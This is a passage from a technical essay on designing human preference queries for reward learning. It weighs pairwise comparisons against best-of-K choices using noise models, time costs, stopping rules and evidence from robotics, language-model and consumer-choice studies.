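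Even comparing pairs becomes tiring if there are too many. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, had participants watch videos of a robot and express their preferences in several ways. Comparing every pair of settings took up to 153 questions. On every scale of the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated this as more burdensome than giving feedback in their own words.

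That is a poor argument against pairs in general, because a learner that selects its questions needs far fewer of them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants answered roughly 15 queries about robot behaviour in about seven minutes, averaging 27 seconds each. At that speed, 153 questions would take more than an hour.

Workload also depends on which pairs people see. Participants in *CRED* (2026) answered six pairwise questions per task and reported a median workload of 1.83 with one method of choosing the pairs, and 2.67 and 2.33 with two others.

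### Evidence from trajectories, images and text

No published experiment seems to have asked people to pick the best of several robot trajectories while varying how many they were shown. The closest evidence comes from images and text, and most of it covers only one set size.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-four choices to train a language model. Hired workers read a prompt and picked the best of four continuations or summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the picks with the softmax formula. They showed four options so that a worker could judge four texts after reading the prompt only once.

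The answers were noisy. When the researchers answered the same questions, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired workers 38% of the time when choosing the continuation with the most positive sentiment and 46% of the time when choosing summaries of online posts. The researchers note that many of the texts were similar because they came from the same model. The low agreement can't be attributed to the number of options without a comparable agreement rate for choices between two options. The disagreement also reflects differences in taste as well as mistakes.

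Even so, 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach the model a style. People preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear further improvement. Many individual errors cancel out over thousands of answers, but a robot owner who answers 15 questions can't rely on that.

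Pairwise choices are noisy too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers from a language model and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, though with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

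These figures give a rough idea of how reliable people are. If someone picks one answer with probability $p$ each time, their two picks agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p = 0.8$. Someone who picked A over C 80% of the time would have a $\beta$ of about 1.4, between the values of 1 and 2 in the robot example. This estimate assumes that all the comparisons were equally hard and that people's tastes didn't change over three days.

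*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct argument for larger sets. It describes a website for ranking programs that generate images and videos. By default, a visitor sees four outputs for the same prompt and either picks the best or ranks them. In simulated votes on 50 programs, sets of four needed about half as many votes as pairs to produce a stable ranking. The ranking improved faster at first with sets of six but kept fluctuating later, so the researchers chose four.

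They also report that their system needed 716 votes, 16.3 times fewer than the 11,692 needed by the Elo system, a rating method from chess that other sites use with pairs. But most of this improvement comes from other differences between the two systems, in how they model the programs' abilities and choose which programs to compare.

If people cast half as many votes on sets twice as large, they look at about the same number of outputs. Li and colleagues instead count clicks. They count one pick from $K$ outputs as $K - 1$ pairwise comparisons, so a pick from four would be three times as efficient as a pairwise vote. They argue that people can judge several images or videos quickly. This makes counting clicks reasonable for images, but less so for videos, which take time to watch even when they are easy to judge. Their comparison of set sizes used simulated voters, so it doesn't measure whether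 people make more mistakes with six outputs than with two.

In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), participants who saw nine alternative analyses instead of three found the material more mentally demanding, with an effect size of 0.22. Increasing the number from three to nine added less benefit than showing alternatives in the first place, and *Agentic Path Maps* suggests that a sample of analyses could be a good compromise. Participants were updating an estimate and didn't have to pick the best analysis, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in best-of-many choices.

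Designers often set the limit by a rule of thumb. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a system that searches a database for the item a user would like most. Including more attributes in each question reduced the number of questions but made each one harder, so the researchers stopped at seven, citing research on how much people can comfortably process. Their limit applies to attributes, such as the price or size of a house, so it doesn't justify showing a person seven trajectories.

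### Evidence from product choices

Economists have studied the effect of set size more directly, using surveys in which people choose among products or services. They often fit a softmax model whose noise level depends on the design of the question, which amounts to estimating $\beta$ as a function of $K$.

DeShazo and Fermo reported in 2002 that the noise in people's choices first fell and then rose as the number of options increased. The noise may fall at first because people who see few options may like none of them and choose carelessly. If the same pattern holds for trajectories, people could choose more reliably from three or four than from two.

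In a 2005 study by Caussade and colleagues, drivers in Santiago, Chile, chose among hypothetical routes. The researchers varied the number of routes from three to five, along with the number of attributes, the number of questions and other features of the survey. Choices were most consistent when people saw four routes, but the number of attributes affected consistency more than the number of routes did. People also became more consistent over roughly the first nine questions and less consistent after that, which suggests they learned at first and then got tired. The study never offered only two routes, so it can't show whether four options are better than two.

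Much larger sets are thought to make choosing harder, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In a well-known experiment that Iyengar and Lepper published in 2000, shoppers could taste jams at a stand in a shop. About 30% of those who stopped at a stand with six jams later bought one, compared with 3% at a stand with 24.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in a 2010 meta-analysis and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, although the results varied widely between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants in 2015 to explain this variation. They found that overload depends on how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences and what they want to achieve by choosing.

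These meta-analyses are weak evidence about best-of-many choice queries. Many of the experiments compared showing about six options with showing two dozen or more, while someone designing a robot query would typically be deciding between two options and four or five. The experiments also measured outcomes such as whether people bought anything or were satisfied with their choice, and a person can be satisfied without picking the option with the highest reward.

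The surveys are closer to best-of-many queries, since they use small sets and measure consistency. But someone reading a table of routes can recheck any number in a second, while someone watching robot videos has to remember or replay them. People also know roughly how much they value a shorter drive, but many have never thought about how close a robot arm should come to a stove. Both differences suggest reliability would fall sooner with trajectories than with products as options are added, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

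### If reliability falls with the number of options

A simple way to model these errors is to let $\beta$ depend on $K$:

$$\beta_K = \beta_2 \left(\frac{2}{K}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, people are equally reliable at every set size. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta$ halves when the set grows from two to four. This formula is only an illustration, and the survey by DeShazo and Fermo suggests that $\beta$ could rise before it falls as the set grows. But researchers do let $\beta$ vary with circumstances. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), for example, uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which $\beta$ reflects how committed the annotator is.

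In the robot example, the best pair yields 0.473 bits at $\beta = 2$, while all four options yield 0.320 bits at $\beta = 1$. Halving $\beta$ therefore more than cancels the advantage of the larger set, which now yields about a third less information than the pair did.

The following table, calculated from the same example, gives the value of $\beta$ at which the set of four is as informative as the best pair. The last column shows how often the person picks her true favourite from the four at that $\beta$.

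| $\beta$ with a pair | Best pair (bits) | All four at the same $\beta$ (bits) | $\beta$ at which all four only match the pair | Correct picks from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.85 | Falls from 53% to 49% |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.946 | 1.26 | Falls from 78% to 61% |
| 3 | 0.725 | 1.449 | 1.65 | Falls from 91% to 70% |

A reliable person can become considerably less accurate before four options stop being better than two, but an unreliable person's accuracy only has to drop by four or five percentage points. At a $\beta$ of 1.4, the rough estimate from the repeated text comparisons, the advantage disappears once $\beta$ falls by about a quarter.

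For very unreliable people there is a limit that applies to every set size. Information is then proportional to $\beta^2$ times the variance of the rewards in the set. If each trajectory has its own feature, that variance is proportional to $1 - 1/K$, so a set of $K$ is better than a pair only if

$$\left(\frac{\beta_K}{\beta_2}\right)^2 \cdot 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) > 1$$

For four options, $\beta$ can therefore fall by at most 18%. Since the second factor is always less than 2, no set of any size is worth showing if $\beta$ falls by more than 29%. These limits come from a case that already favours larger sets.

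The learner's model also has to account for the drop in $\beta$, or the learner will select too many large sets. Researchers could estimate the drop by giving people a known goal, such as landing a simulated spacecraft softly, and fitting $\beta$ separately for each set size. They could compare sequential and side-by-side displays the same way.

### How time changes the best set size

The time a question takes can be modelled as a fixed cost $f$ plus a cost $v$ for each trajectory:

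$$T(K) = f + vK$$

The fixed cost includes waiting for the question and reading any instructions. The cost per trajectory is mainly viewing time. In the ideal case, where people make no mistakes and the learner finds $K$ trajectories that are all equally likely to be the favourite, a question yields $\log_2 K$ bits. The best set size is then the one that maximises

$$\frac{\log_2 K}{f + vK}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $K(\ln K - 1) = f/v$, and the best whole number is the one just below or just above the solution. The results below are calculated from this model, not measured in people.

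| Fixed cost, in viewings of one trajectory | Best $K$ | Information per unit of time, compared with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.06 times |
| 1 | 4 | 1.20 times |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 times |
| 4 | 6 | 1.55 times |
| 9 | 8 | 1.94 times |

If a query takes no time beyond viewing its options, larger sets give at most 6% more information per unit of time than pairs. If each query also takes a fixed time equal to four viewings, six options are best, though barely ahead of five (0.2585 bits per viewing time compared with 0.2580). A long fixed time per query is therefore the main reason to use larger sets when people are reliable.

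The 45-second waits that annoyed participants training the Fetch arm add up to more than 11 minutes over 15 questions. If the clips had lasted 10 seconds, the fixed time per question would have equaled 4.5 viewings, and the best number of options under the model would be six. This assumes that a set of six takes no longer to compute than a pair. If the wait grows with $K$, the added time counts toward the time per trajectory, and the best set is smaller.

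Shortening the wait is often easier than enlarging the set. The learner can compute several questions at once, although it then chooses the later ones without the latest answers. It can also use a faster selection method, such as the clustering approach of Dennler and colleagues. For text, the fixed time per question is harder to remove, because the person has to read the prompt before judging any of the answers.

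Errors weaken the case for larger sets. In the robot example, suppose $\beta$ is the same for both set sizes and the goal is to get the most information per unit of time. At $\beta = 2$, the set of four is better than the best pair if each question takes any fixed time beyond viewing, and equal to it otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the set of four is better only if that fixed time exceeds 3.7 viewings. At $\beta = 0.5$, the fixed time has to exceed almost 20 viewings, which for 10-second clips is more than three minutes per question.

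### When to stop asking

The DemPref system includes a rule for weighing information against the person's effort. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost $c(Q)$ and have the learner choose the question that maximises

$$I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$$

The burden of a question can depend on how long it takes to answer, how easy it is to understand, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The learner stops asking when even the best question has a negative value.

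They prove that the learner should stop when even the best question has a negative value, net of its cost. Any series of questions would then have a negative total value too. The information from a series of answers is the sum of what each adds to the previous ones, and on average an answer adds no more after other answers than it would on its own. Each question in the series is therefore worth at most as much as the best question now. If the best question has a non-negative value, asking it loses nothing on average.

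The proof assumes that the series of questions is fixed in advance, but the learner can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Two questions can then be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. Suppose the learner can ask the person in words whether she cares about speed or distance, which gives 1 bit and has a burden of 1.1. It can also ask her to compare A with B or C with D. Each comparison has a burden of 0.6 and gives only half a bit at first, because half the users would answer at random. Every question has a value of −0.1 (information minus burden), so the learner stops. But once it knows which feature she cares about, the right comparison gives a full bit. The two questions together would give 2 bits for a total burden of 1.7.

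This is an artificial case that depends on some questions taking more effort to answer than others, and the rule should work well when the questions are similar. The proof also assumes that questions don't get easier to answer over time. If practice makes them easier, a question that isn't worth asking now could be worth asking later. Growing fatigue doesn't cause this problem, because it only makes later questions less worthwhile.

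To test the rule, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that was lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, on the grounds that such pairs are easier to interpret:

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{i^*}| + \max_{j \neq i^*} |\Psi_j|$$

Here $\Psi$ is the difference between the two feature vectors, $i^*$ is the feature with the largest difference, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. In simulations of all four tasks, from the abstract system to the Fetch arm, the learner stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The results were similar when every question had the same cost $\epsilon$.

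In these simulations, $\epsilon$ makes the burden of a question comparable with bits of information. For each of 100 simulated users, the researchers recorded the value of $\epsilon$ that would have stopped the learner once its estimate of the weights levelled off, meaning that the estimate's alignment with the true weights stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions. They then used the average of these values for 100 new users. This tuned the rule to stop when further questions no longer helped. It doesn't reflect how much people value their time, and nobody in the experiments had to say how many seconds a bit was worth to them.

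To make the rule reflect time, a designer could set $c(Q) = \lambda(f + vK)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of bits that justify one more second of effort. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, the fixed time $f$ is 20 seconds and the time per clip $v$ is 10 seconds. At $\beta = 2$, the best pair in the robot example has a value of 0.473 − 0.40 = 0.073, and the set of four has a value of 0.946 − 0.60 = 0.346. If $\beta$ falls to 1 when the person sees four options, the value of the set becomes −0.28 and the learner should ask about the pair.

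Subtracting a penalty for the person's time works well for deciding when to stop but can choose sets that are too large. For ideal options and people who make no mistakes, the value is $\log_2 K - \lambda(f + vK)$. The fixed term $\lambda f$ is the same for every $K$, so it doesn't affect which set size is best. With the numbers above, the learner would show 14 trajectories, which takes 160 seconds and gives 3.8 bits. In the same time it could ask more than two questions with four options each and get about 5.3 bits.

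The rule considers only one question at a time, so it keeps adding trajectories as long as each is worth watching, even if asking another question would be a better use of the time. Dividing information by time, which Martín-Urcelay and colleagues consider, avoids this. A learner could use the ratio to choose the set size and the subtraction rule to decide when to stop asking questions.

### The case for pairs

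Pairs need less viewing time than the simple time model suggests, because the learner can reuse the last winner in the next pair. In the robot example without errors, the person then reveals 2 bits by watching three trajectories and making two comparisons. A best-of-four choice reveals the same 2 bits, but she has to watch four trajectories and make at least three comparisons. With pairs, she does have to remember the last winner, but no other trajectory.

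With pairwise comparisons, the learner can also use each answer to decide what to show next, whereas with a set of four it must choose all four trajectories before getting any answer about them. Near-copies and decoys also can't distort a single person's answers about one pair.

Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that people should see products in successive pairs even when the aim is to find the best of several. In his example, a consumer likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. She may overlook the coffee and choose juice if she sees all three at once, but she ends up with coffee if she first compares coffee with tea and then the winner with juice. In his model, people with limited attention find the best product more often this way if their pairwise choices are accurate enough. The argument is theoretical, and he accepts that the sequence can take more mental effort.

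In the robot example, the result depends heavily on the user's attention. Suppose the speed user compares the four trajectories two at a time in a random order, always keeping the winner, with $\beta = 2$. She ends up with A 81% of the time, compared with 78% if she picks from all four at once with the same $\beta$. That is a small gain for answering three questions instead of one. But if seeing four at once reduces her $\beta$ to 1, she picks A only 53% of the time.

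### The case for larger sets

Larger sets are most useful when a question takes a lot of time or effort regardless of the number of options, and judging another option is quick. Someone who has read a long prompt can compare four short answers without reading it again, and someone looking at images can often rule out the bad ones immediately. With pairs, the person would have to repeat the slow part of the task for every bit of information. If computing a question takes 45 seconds and the learner can't do it in advance, halving the number of questions saves the person far more time than watching two additional clips takes.

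Side-by-side images also remove most of the effort of remembering the options, and that effort is the most plausible reason for $\beta$ to fall. If the surveys of product choices are a guide, people may even choose more consistently from four options than from three, and seeing more options can help them discover what they want. A person who has never owned a robot may not know that she dislikes fast movements until she sees a slow one next to them.

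The trajectories should also differ in ways that matter to the person, and she should clearly prefer one of them. These conditions are easiest to meet early on, when the reward is still very uncertain and the learner can show very different behaviours. Later, the learner often needs a comparison between two specific trajectories. If a third is included and the person picks it, her choice doesn't show which of the other two she prefers.

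For long videos or a physical robot, where each trajectory is slow to watch and hard to remember, pairs are safer unless the wait between questions is also long. For images or short texts with a shared prompt, three to six options are reasonable if people can see them together and choose reliably. These ranges come from the time model and indirect evidence, so a designer who expects many users should compare two or three different set sizes, measuring how long people take and how often they give the same answer when a question is repeated.
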